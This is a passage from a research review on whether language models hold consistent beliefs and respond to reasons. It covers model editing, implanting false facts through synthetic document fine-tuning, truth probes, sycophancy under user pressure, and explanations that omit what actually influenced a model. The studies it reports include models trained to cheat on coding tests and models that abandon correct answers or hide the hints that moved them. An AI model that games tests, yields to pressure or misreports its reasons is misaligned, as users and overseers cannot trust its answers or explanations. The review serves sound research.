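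When a model reasons in writing, every sentence adds to its context, which makes unexplained changes in its answer harder to identify. The model might change its answer because a new step gave it a good reason to, or because it made a mistake. Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, avoided part of this problem by using multiple-choice questions on which every option is acceptable. A model cannot fail such a question through lack of knowledge, so the researchers could focus on whether its belief stayed consistent as the text grew.

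Size alone did not make models more consistent. Further pre-training on code and mathematics did, but the models that received it also made more logical errors. A model can therefore keep giving the same answer while making errors in its written argument. In such a case, the argument is unlikely to be the reason for the answer, even if it appears to support it.

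## Whether changing one stored belief changes what follows from it

Withdrawing a statement from a conversation doesn't change a model's weights. Researchers can also change the weights directly so that the model gives a new answer to one question, which they call model editing. They can then ask the model other questions whose answers depend on the new one. If the edit changed a belief, the answers to those questions should change too, whereas a model that has only learned to produce one new sentence will answer them as before.

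Suppose a model has stored the fact that a novelist, Marta Lind, was born in Oslo, and an engineer changes the stored birthplace to Lima. The model should now give Peru as her country of birth, because Lima is there, and it should still give the same title for her first novel. Most people born in Lima are Peruvian and grow up speaking Spanish, so the model should become more confident that both are true of Lind. It shouldn't be certain, because her parents may have been Norwegian diplomats.

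Say that 90 per cent of people born in Lima are Peruvian citizens and 1 per cent of people born in Oslo are. If the edit gives the model a credence of 0.95 in Lima and 0.05 in Oslo, then

cr(Peruvian) = 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.86

This calculation uses only her birthplace. If the model had also been trained on dozens of reviews calling her a Norwegian writer, it should give a lower number, because the reviews are separate evidence about her nationality.

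### An edited model and an ideal Bayesian agent

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues ran this kind of test in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024). They trained a model from scratch, so they controlled all of its training text. They turned 100,000 facts from the public database Wikidata into bare sentences such as "Arthur Green occupation architect". Some facts made others likely. For example, a person's birthplace suggested their citizenship, and their place of education suggested their occupation. The researchers also deliberately included contradictions. They wrote ten sentences for each fact, of which at least six gave the main answer and the rest could give others. Further sentences used "and", "or", "not", "true" and "false".

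The text contained 204 million tokens, and the model had only 83 million weights. After about five passes through the text, the model gave the main answer for over 90 per cent of the facts.

For comparison, Hase and colleagues built an ideal Bayesian agent that learned from the same text by counting sentences. For a basic fact, such as where someone studied, its credence in an answer is

(sentences giving that answer + 1) / (all sentences about the fact + number of possible answers)

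With ten sentences split 6, 2, 1 and 1 among four possible universities, the agent's credence in the most common one is 7/14, or 0.5. The agent treats an edit as extra sentences, just enough to raise its credence in the new answer to 0.95. Switching to a university that had only one sentence would take 226 extra sentences. The agent then recalculates the person's likely occupation in the way shown above for Lind's citizenship.

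They edited the language model by adding *uv*ᵀ to some of its weight matrices, where *u* and *v* are lists of numbers. They adjusted these numbers in 40 small steps to make the new answer more probable. The table covers the edits after which the agent also changed its answer to a related question. Accuracy is the percentage of cases in which the model's top answer matched the agent's, and the gap is the average difference between their probabilities.

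| Question | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| The related fact | 97 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| The first kind of fact, about someone else | 91 | 90 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| The second kind of fact, about someone else | 98 | 98 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The edits changed the targeted facts and left facts about other people almost untouched, but the model gave the right new answer to the related question in only 1 per cent of cases. For example, Hase and colleagues changed the university that the model associated with Grace Stone Coates. In their artificial world, this made her more likely to be a politician than a Hollywood producer, but the model's answer did not reflect this.

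The 1 per cent figure probably overstates the failure. The Bayesian agent infers a person's occupation only from her place of education and ignores sentences that state her occupation directly. The model had read ten such sentences, which mostly agreed. Someone who learned that an obituary had named the wrong university for Coates would not usually conclude that she had never produced a film. The result shows that edits did not change related beliefs as the rules of that world required, but it is weaker evidence that the model ignored a good reason.

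The edits also didn't carry over to other wordings of the same claim. The model would complete "Grace Stone Coates educated at" with the new university but not rate the completed sentence as true. Across all edits, the average gap between the probability of the completion and the probability that the sentence was true, which should be equal, rose from 0.40 to 0.52. The model's probabilities for a claim and its negation, which should add up to 1, were off by 0.22 before the edits and 0.23 after them. The model was therefore already incoherent before the edits, and Hase and colleagues suspect that it never learned what words such as "not" and "or" mean. Larger models have learned these words, but there is little evidence on how they handle such edits. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that one larger model got a third of the logical consequences right,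 based on only nine edits, and another got half right, based on eight.

Hofweber and colleagues cite this experiment as showing that the model's probabilities tracked the contradictions in its training text, but the figures support this only loosely. Before any edit, the model's probabilities differed from the agent's by about 0.24 on average, although the two usually agreed on the top answer. Hase and colleagues also describe only one training text, so the experiment doesn't compare a more contradictory text with a less contradictory one.

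### What a correct edit would be

Grading an edited model's answers requires knowing the correct ones, and often nobody can work them out. Hase and colleagues give the example of learning that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, and philosophers have no agreed way to decide which possibility is closest to the world as it was.

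The right answer can also depend on what else the model believes. Suppose every raven seen so far has been black and only one object in the world remains unseen. If that object turns out to be a green apple, then all ravens are black. If billions of objects remain unseen, the apple is almost no evidence that all ravens are black. Two believers can therefore draw different conclusions from the same fact without either making a mistake, and a researcher who doesn't know a model's other beliefs can't tell whether a surprising conclusion is a bad one.

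An engineer's edit also contains only the new sentence, with no information about its source. When a person hears that Seattle's Space Needle is in London, she considers who is speaking and whether they are joking. Developers want a model to accept their corrections but resist a user's falsehoods, even when the wording is identical.

The most drastic edits would be the best test of an editing method, but they are also the hardest to score because it is unclear what should follow from them. For example, if a model is edited to say that the Moon is made of cheese, should it also say that the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and called it rock? Hase and colleagues add that even a perfect reasoner would not trace every consequence of every new fact, because it would have other tasks to do.

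Researchers don't always agree on whether a change in a related fact is a success or a fault. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) gives the example of an edit to a person's birthplace that also changes other facts about them, and treats this as an unintended side effect. That description would fit a changed answer about Lind's first novel, but keeping the old answer about her citizenship would be a mistake.

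A failed edit therefore has several possible causes. The editing method may be poor, the model may be unable to keep its beliefs consistent, or it may be imitating its training text and have no single set of beliefs to keep consistent. Hase and colleagues point out that the failure alone doesn't show which of these is the cause.

### Facts implanted with thousands of documents

In a newer method, synthetic document fine-tuning, researchers train a model on many invented articles, textbooks and reports in which the new fact is true, instead of giving it just one sentence. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used this method to implant 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. For each fact, the researchers described a world in which it was true, had another model turn the description into 40,000 documents, and mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The facts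 ranged from plausible reports of recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

One false fact that Slocum and colleagues implanted in a model was that cakes bake at 450 degrees Fahrenheit instead of 350. To see whether it had spread, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Implanted facts generally carried over to tasks like these, though the least plausible ones carried over less reliably. When the researchers inserted facts by directly editing the model's weights, the facts spread poorly, as Hase and colleagues had also found.

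It is unclear how much of this spread is inference. The descriptions of the invented worlds included implications of each fact, so the training documents may have stated some of the tested consequences. When the researchers trained the model on paraphrases of one description instead of varied documents, it did about as well on direct questions but much worse on questions about consequences. They conclude that variety forces the model to connect the fact with what it learned earlier. But varied documents may also mention more consequences. Researchers could test this by removing every document that mentions oven maintenance, training the model on the rest, and then asking it about the maintenance budget.

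The implanted facts also survived challenges. When Slocum and colleagues told the model that its recent training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense, it relied on the false fact only slightly less. In debates with another model that pointed out contradictions, it usually kept to the fact and often argued back. Models that had the false fact only in their instructions gave it up much more often. A model instructed to pretend did too, which suggests that the trained models were doing more than pretending. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* cautions that role play remains possible for implanted facts, as for any other apparent belief. Keeping to the false fact is also not a clear sign of responding to reasons, since the opponent in the debates was right.

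A standard truth probe classified most implanted facts as true and the facts they replaced as false. But it did the same when the false fact was only in the instructions, even though the model soon abandoned such facts when challenged. So this kind of probe can't distinguish a lasting belief from a claim that a model goes along with for one conversation.

For a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B, trained probes to pick out the false ones, and tested the probes on subjects left out of their training. The probes identified most of the false facts, but missed all of those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about plausible earlier events. Even when a probe identifies a fact as false, the model may still believe it. The invented documents used words such as "surprising" more often than ordinary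 web pages do, and the probe seems to have partly detected how normal a statement was.

### Uneven spread and side effects

An online post, *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, measured the spread with probes in two smaller models, Llama-3 3B and 8B. The false facts concerned how to bake cakes, the discovery of a dwarf planet, and arithmetic that gives different results in different places. For each fact, the post used a language model to write 20 statements that the fact would make more likely, along with their negations, all checked by hand. The table shows how far the average probe readings moved on a scale from 0 to 1. The last two columns show the sum of the average for the consequences and the average for their negations, which should be 1.

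| False fact and model | Implanted fact | Consequences | Negations | Sum before | Sum after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cakes, 3B | +0.53 | +0.27 | −0.06 | 0.88 | 1.09 |
| Cakes, 8B | +0.38 | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Planet, 3B | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0.00 | 1.20 | 1.25 |
| Planet, 8B | +0.09 | −0.06 | −0.03 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Arithmetic, 3B | +0.21 | +0.10 | −0.22 | 1.23 | 1.11 |
| Arithmetic, 8B | +0.54 | +0.16 | −0.26 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

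In the larger model, only the fact about arithmetic clearly spread to its consequences. The model also learned the new fact about cakes, but the readings for that fact's consequences did not change. The readings did not become more coherent either. On average, the sums were 0.12 away from 1 before the training and 0.15 away after it.

Training on the false facts also narrowed the gap between the readings for unrelated true and false statements. In the 8B model, the average gap fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on two sets of ordinary conversations left it unchanged, but training on a set of mathematics problems lowered it to 0.75, so false content may not be the only cause.

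Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, found that training Qwen3-14B on invented documents about an AI model with an unusual habit also made it more inclined to treat fictional things as real. The probability it gave to the Tyrell Corporation, a company from the film *Blade Runner*, being real rose from 3 to 53 per cent, and the probability for Harry Potter rose from 1 to 55 per cent. The documents gave it no reason to change either probability. Putting a special tag at the start of every document, as Slocum and colleagues did, roughly halved the average probability that a model trained this way gave to fictional things being real.

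Nutter and colleagues reduced the damage by training the pre-trained version of the model on the documents, then adding the resulting change in weights to the fine-tuned version. This "graft" implanted the intended beliefs roughly as strongly, but the probability for the Tyrell Corporation rose only to 18 per cent. In a separate test with five false facts, grafting avoided 73 per cent of the damage to beliefs about made-up things. How much an implanted fact disturbs unrelated beliefs therefore depends partly on when developers introduce it, which is unrelated to the evidence for that fact.

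A belief should also affect what its holder learns next. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) implanted in a model the view that cheating on coding tests is acceptable because it exposes flaws in them. The model defended this view when challenged. But when later training taught it to cheat, it became more malicious in general, not less, than a model without that view.

### An outside cause and a reason

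Hofweber and colleagues regard an edit as a change imposed from outside. Unlike a response to reasons, an edit does not depend on evidence for the new belief. If Lind's biographer finds a birth record in Lima, she changes her mind because of the record, and she would change it back if the record proved to be a forgery. An engineer who adds *uv*ᵀ to a model's weights gets the new answer whether or not such a record exists.

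Training on documents is a less obvious case, because documents can present evidence. Some of Slocum and colleagues' results look like the weighing of evidence. Training implanted a false fact more firmly when the model had assigned it a higher probability beforehand, and a careful reader would also need less persuasion to accept a plausible claim. But replacing the people and institutions in the documents with well-known or fictional ones, or removing them altogether, made no clear difference. A careful reader would normally consider who was speaking, although she might stop doing so after reading 40,000 documents that all agreed.

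The way training works also counts against treating it as a change of mind. Training adjusts the weights to make the documents' words easier to predict, whether or not the model would judge those documents reliable if asked. Hase and colleagues doubt that a little more training of this kind would engage any ability a model has to revise its beliefs, because predicting a fixed text never required it to revise anything. As contrary evidence, they cite an experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues in which models sometimes learned more from sources that had proved informative. Grafting is an even clearer case of an outside cause, because the change in weights comes from a pre-trained model. Hofweber and colleagues hold that such a model has no beliefs, so on their view the change did not come from a model revising its beliefs.

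If a model held an implanted belief because of the documents, it should drop the belief when told that someone made them up. The warning about false training data had little effect, but it didn't name the false fact, and a person who hears only that one of her beliefs is false can't tell which to give up. In a fairer experiment, researchers would give the model a reason to doubt the figure of 450 degrees by telling it that someone had fabricated 40,000 documents about baking temperatures. As a control, they would tell another copy the same thing about documents on tyre pressures, which is no reason to doubt that figure.

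Hofweber and colleagues hold a truthfully trained model to coherence norms after an edit, whatever caused the edit. If it now believes that Lind was born in Lima, it should not also believe that she was born in Norway. Slocum and colleagues' model with the false law of gravity did not meet this standard. It used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when they asked it to criticise a text stating it.

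The model did not cause this conflict, just as a patient who wakes from brain surgery with contradictory beliefs did not cause hers. She would be at fault only if she noticed the contradiction and left it alone. An edited model should also have a chance to notice and resolve the contradiction. Hase and colleagues' small model had no such chance because it answered at once with a single name. Slocum and colleagues let Qwen3-32B reason about cakes. In one case, it considered the common advice of 350 degrees, weighed this against 450, and settled on 450. This removed the contradiction by keeping the false belief, which coherence alone allows.

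## Whether models are moved by reasons or by pressure and hidden cues

Slocum and colleagues' model defended a false belief against good objections. Other models drop correct answers when a user merely disagrees, so a model that changes its answer after an objection may not be responding to a reason.

Researchers can test whether a model is moved by reasons or by pressure by proposing the same new answer with different support. Suppose a model adds up a restaurant bill and answers $84, and the user says the total should be $90. She might point out that the model left out a $6 dessert, which is a good reason to change the answer. She might instead say that last week's bill came to $90, which is a bad reason, or she might just insist. A model that responds to reasons should change its answer often after the first reply and seldom after the second. It should give insistence some weight, because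 the user may be holding the bill, but less than it gives the missing dessert. Researchers also need to ask the question again without any objection, because models sometimes change their answers by chance.

### Argument and insistence

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, came close to this comparison. They tested eight models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, on multiple-choice questions, then challenged each model with a different answer that another model had given. The other model's answer was right when the tested model had been wrong, and wrong when the tested model had been right. The table shows how often, on average, the tested models adopted the other model's answer.

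| Challenge | Model had been wrong (%) | Model had been right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Formal, with the other model's full reasoning | 66.4 | 45.2 |
| Formal, with half the reasoning removed | 51.9 | 34.3 |
| Formal, with the answer only | 31.7 | 16.4 |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 64.5 | 42.5 |
| "The answer should be C." | 92.9 | 75.7 |

The flat assertion in the last row made models abandon three-quarters of their correct answers, far more than a full argument did. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the formal challenges also asked the model to consider its earlier analysis, and "The answer should be C" may read like a correction from someone with the answer key. But the assertion gives no more support for C than the formal challenge with the answer only, and models abandoned correct answers at a rate 59 percentage points higher after the assertion.

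Arguments also had an effect, but it was only somewhat larger when the model's answer was wrong. Adding the full reasoning to a formal challenge made models 35 points more likely to give up a wrong answer and 29 points more likely to give up a right one. Without the reasoning, models were already about 15 points more likely to give up wrong answers than right ones, and adding it widened that gap only to 21 points. Arguments can't explain the original gap, which may exist because models are less sure of the answers they get wrong.

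A separate check by Kim and Khashabi gives somewhat better evidence that the quality of an argument matters. Another model gave each argument in 319 pairs a score out of 25. On average, the challenger's argument scored 0.9 points higher than the tested model's own when the tested model changed its answer, and 2.6 points lower when it kept its answer.

*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that, under pushback, its two models abandoned 42 and 43 per cent of their correct answers but corrected only 12.5 and 14 per cent of their wrong ones. If insistence made the models check their work, they should have corrected mistakes at least as often as they introduced them.

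Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, tried to remove the social pressure and leave only the argument. They had a model write an argument for a wrong option. In a new session, they let it answer the question correctly, then showed it the argument and told it that "this reasoning supports another choice". Without extended reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B gave up 97 per cent of its correct answers, GPT-5.1 23 per cent and Qwen3.5-35B 17.5 per cent. On average, ten-sentence arguments were hardly more effective than one-sentence ones.

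Telling the models that they had written the argument themselves in an earlier session raised the rate for all seven, by 7 points on average. A person would also take her own earlier reasoning seriously. But the message did not mention that the models had been instructed to write the arguments, so their extra trust was a response to misleading evidence.

### What a changed answer hides

In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, a study of models' excessive agreement with users, Huang and Zhang (2026) asked eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for verdicts on 240 short moral stories. They then replayed each conversation with an objection and, as a control that many experiments lack, without one. When the user stated the opposite verdict fairly confidently, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than in the control. When the user mildly questioned the verdict without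 proposing another, the difference was only 5 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 was affected more by the question (22 points) than by the opposite verdict (13 points). Neither kind of objection affected Claude Opus 5's verdicts.

The effects were nearly 40 points larger on stories where a model's own verdicts had been divided. This fits Dies and colleagues' finding that less stable beliefs shift more when challenged. The difference is also partly reasonable, since another person's opinion should count for more when a question is hard to answer on one's own.

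Huang and Zhang also tested whether a model's own reasons protected its verdict. Before the user objected, they put either the verdict alone or the verdict with the model's rationale into the conversation. For the five models that gave way noticeably when only the verdict was present, adding the rationale reduced the effect of the user's opinion by only 6 points. Filler text of the same length, which claimed careful thought but gave no argument, provided much of the same protection. The appearance of reasoning therefore seems to have mattered more than the reasons themselves.

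On arithmetic problems, one model recalculated after a challenge and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any work. Counting changed answers doesn't distinguish these two cases. *FIGS* (2026) illustrates the problem with 55 conversations in which a user gives GPT-5.6 Luna good new evidence. A standard sycophancy test counted 25 of them as failures because the model had changed sides, but in 14 of those 25, changing sides was the correct response.

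### How much another opinion should count

Bayes' theorem gives a standard for how far a disagreement should move someone. Suppose a question has two options, and a model has a credence *p* in its own answer. An adviser who is right with probability *a* chooses the other option. If their errors are independent, the model's odds on its own answer should become

[*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *a*) / *a*]

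The result is above 1 whenever *p* is greater than *a*, so the model should keep its answer when its confidence is higher than the adviser's reliability. If its credence is 0.9 and the adviser is right 70 per cent of the time, the odds fall from 9 to about 3.9, and its credence falls to 0.79.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) used this standard in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* to test Gemma 3 12B on the latitudes of cities. They gave it the answer and stated accuracy of a fictitious second model, and usually either hid or displayed Gemma's own first answer. Gemma changed its answer more often when the adviser was more accurate, as it should. But when its first answer was hidden, it gave contrary advice far too much weight. With an adviser of 70 per cent accuracy, it usually kept its answer only if its confidence was above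 about 0.96, although 0.70 should have been enough. With an adviser of 50 per cent accuracy, which is no better than a coin toss, it usually switched if its confidence was below 0.77.

On average, contrary advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.6 times as far as Bayes' theorem required, compared with 1.1 times for supporting advice. Displaying Gemma's first answer made it switch less often after contrary advice, 39 per cent of the time instead of 85, and raised its confidence even when there was no advice. The displayed answer gave it no new information, so this rise was not a response to a reason either.

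Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, ran a similar test on newer models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, and Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5). For each question, they suggested the same wrong answer but attributed it to different sources. The models adopted it more often as the source's stated accuracy rose, and far more often when it came from an expert or reference work than from the user. When the user and a trustworthy source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer switched to the source's more often than to the user's.

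Shapira and colleagues also tested the common explanation that models yield because training rewards them for pleasing users. In some cases, they told the models that only a private grader would see the answer. The user's false claim had about as much effect as it did otherwise. They conclude that models treat a user's claim as evidence and give it too much weight.

These models therefore show the pattern that reasons-responsiveness requires, since better support moves them more, but they differ in how well they weigh that support. In a test where half the suggestions were correct, Sonnet 5 gave a user's unsupported opinion almost as much weight as a trustworthy source's, adopting 78 per cent of the user's suggestions and 98 per cent of the source's. Opus 5 adopted 21 and 27 per cent respectively, so it resisted pressure by rejecting most suggestions, including at least 46 per cent of the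 correct ones from trustworthy sources.

Shapira and colleagues also looked for the mechanism in two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They found 1,000 weights in each model that supported yielding to users and set them to zero. The models then yielded less and did about as well as before on unrelated tasks, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers searched separately for the weights that support deference to reliable sources, they found about a third of the same 1,000. At least in these models, insistence and good evidence seem to work partly through the same mechanism, which makes yielding to users look more like poor weighing of evidence than a separate tendency to please.

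### Giving up basic facts

In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested models on claims that a sensible believer should hardly ever give up, such as that the Earth is round, that people landed on the Moon, and that 2 + 2 = 4. A user appealed to friendship, questioned whether a model can know anything, exploited the model's earlier concessions, and criticised the way it argued, but gave no evidence against any particular claim.

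All eight models from the October 2025 group gave in to appeals to friendship or trust. GPT-4o said that the Earth is flat after a user asked it to trust her judgement over its own. In February 2026, Sokol and colleagues repeated the test on eight successors. Models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 resisted the social appeals, often by pointing out the manipulation, but they also gave in after more philosophical challenges.

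The paper does not report how often this happened. Sokol and colleagues ran each conversation five times and counted a failure if the model gave way in any of them, either by endorsing the falsehood or by suspending judgement.

Friendship is no reason to think that the Earth is flat, but the philosophical challenge is harder to classify because it is an argument that the model, having learned everything from data it cannot check, should be equally uncertain about every claim. A common reply to arguments of this kind, which G. E. Moore made famous, is that we can be more certain of ordinary facts than of the sceptic's premises. According to Sokol and colleagues, no model responded in a similar way by keeping the claim while admitting that it couldn't answer the argument. They say the models held out when they had a rebuttal and gave way when they did not. On this description, the models were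 responding to arguments but did not recognise when an argument must be wrong.

A follow-up question about an unrelated claim could help separate the effect of argument from that of pressure. The sceptical argument applies equally to every claim, so a model that gave up 2 + 2 = 4 because of it should also become unsure that Oslo is in Norway. If the model doubted only the claim the user was attacking, the pressure probably influenced it more than the argument did. A probe could also check whether the model's truth reading changed or only its words did, since Lampinen and colleagues found that such readings can reverse during a conversation.

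The February models' resistance to social appeals is the clearest sign of improvement, because Sokol and colleagues gave both generations the same test. Elsewhere, differences within a generation are as striking. Among the Qwen3.5 models in *Who Flips?*, the smallest gave up correct answers 64 per cent of the time and the largest 17.5 per cent. Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, from the same company and generation, differ by 57 points in how often they adopt a user's suggestion. Current models can be much more resistant to pressure than those of 2024, but a buyer could not assume this of any particular model.

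### The reasons a model names

Even when a model has a good reason for an answer, it may give a different one. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) compared the reasons models gave with the reasons that best explained their choices. In one task, a model chose between two drugs, each rated low, medium or high for efficacy, safety, durability and how easily patients could keep taking it. The model then said which attribute had mattered most. Other tasks concerned public policies and software. The study tested four models, including GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-14B, each with and without extended reasoning.

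Freedman and Toni fitted a formula to each model's choices on 400 problems per subject and tested it on 100 new ones. If *P* is the probability of choosing option A, then

ln[*P* / (1 − *P*)] = *β*₀ + *β*₁*d*₁ + *β*₂*d*₂ + *β*₃*d*₃ + *β*₄*d*₄

Each *d* is the number of levels by which A is better than B on one attribute, and each *β* is the weight the model gives to that attribute. Suppose the weights are 1.2 for efficacy, 1.0 for safety and 0.4 for durability, and *β*₀ is zero. Drug A is better by one level on efficacy and two on durability, but worse by one level on safety, and the drugs are equal on the fourth attribute. The sum is 1.2 + 0.8 − 1.0 = 1.0, so the model chooses A with a probability of 0.73. Efficacy contributes most to the choice, so it counts as the driver under this formula.

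The formula predicted 80.4 per cent of the models' choices on new problems. The attribute a model named was the one that contributed most to its choice only 61.0 per cent of the time. Some of these matches could be luck, because at most three attributes can favour an option and often only one or two do. Some of the mismatches are also unimportant, because two attributes contributed almost equally. The mismatch rate was 42 per cent in the closest cases and 11 per cent when one attribute clearly dominated.

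Freedman and Toni tested which attribute mattered in 314 cases where the attribute the model named differed from the driver, by removing one or the other from the prompt. Removing the driver changed the choice in 59 per cent of cases, and removing the named attribute changed it in 36 per cent. The formula was therefore often a better guide to the model's reasons than the model's own report. Extended reasoning brought reports closer to the formula on all three subjects for three of the models, but made the match worse for the fourth, Ministral 3 14B.

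The models still chose for relevant reasons. When Freedman and Toni replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging, that attribute drove the choice in fewer than 2 per cent of cases, and the models almost never named it.

### Influences missing from the explanation

A reasoning model's written steps may not show what moved it. In a 2025 experiment cited by Freedman and Toni, Yanda Chen and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. Among cases where the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent.

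Asking a model why it changed its answer may not reveal whether reasons or pressure moved it. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) describes models that abandoned correct answers after a prompt presented an alternative without attributing it to anyone. Asked to justify the change, they argued for the new answer on its merits in most of their explanations. In some, they appealed to other people or to a consensus, although the prompt had mentioned neither.

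People also invent explanations, which psychologists call confabulation. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right. When they explained their choice, they did not mention the pair's position, which had influenced them even though it was no reason to prefer that pair.

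Changing an answer without an adequate reason is a separate failure from misdescribing the reason for it, and only the first counts directly against reasons-responsiveness. A model fails in the first way if it gives up a correct sum because a user insists, or follows an adviser who is no more accurate than chance. A model that chooses a drug because it is more effective, but says it chose the drug for its safety, has responded to a reason and misdescribed it. It can still show the intelligible pattern that Fischer and Ravizza require. Misdescription matters more on Sellars's view, which ties having reasons to being able to give them. It also matters in practice, because anyone who relies on the model's explanation may correct the wrong thing.

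A model that follows a hint without mentioning it may be failing to respond to reasons, or only failing to report them. A professor's opinion is some evidence about the answer, so a model that silently follows it may be responding to a reason. Researchers could test this by telling the model in some prompts that the professor had been right on 90 per cent of similar questions, and in others that the professor had done no better than chance. If the model followed only the reliable professor, it would be treating the hint as evidence, even if its written reasoning never mentioned it. If it followed both equally often, the professor's reliability would be making no difference to its answers, however well written its explanation was.
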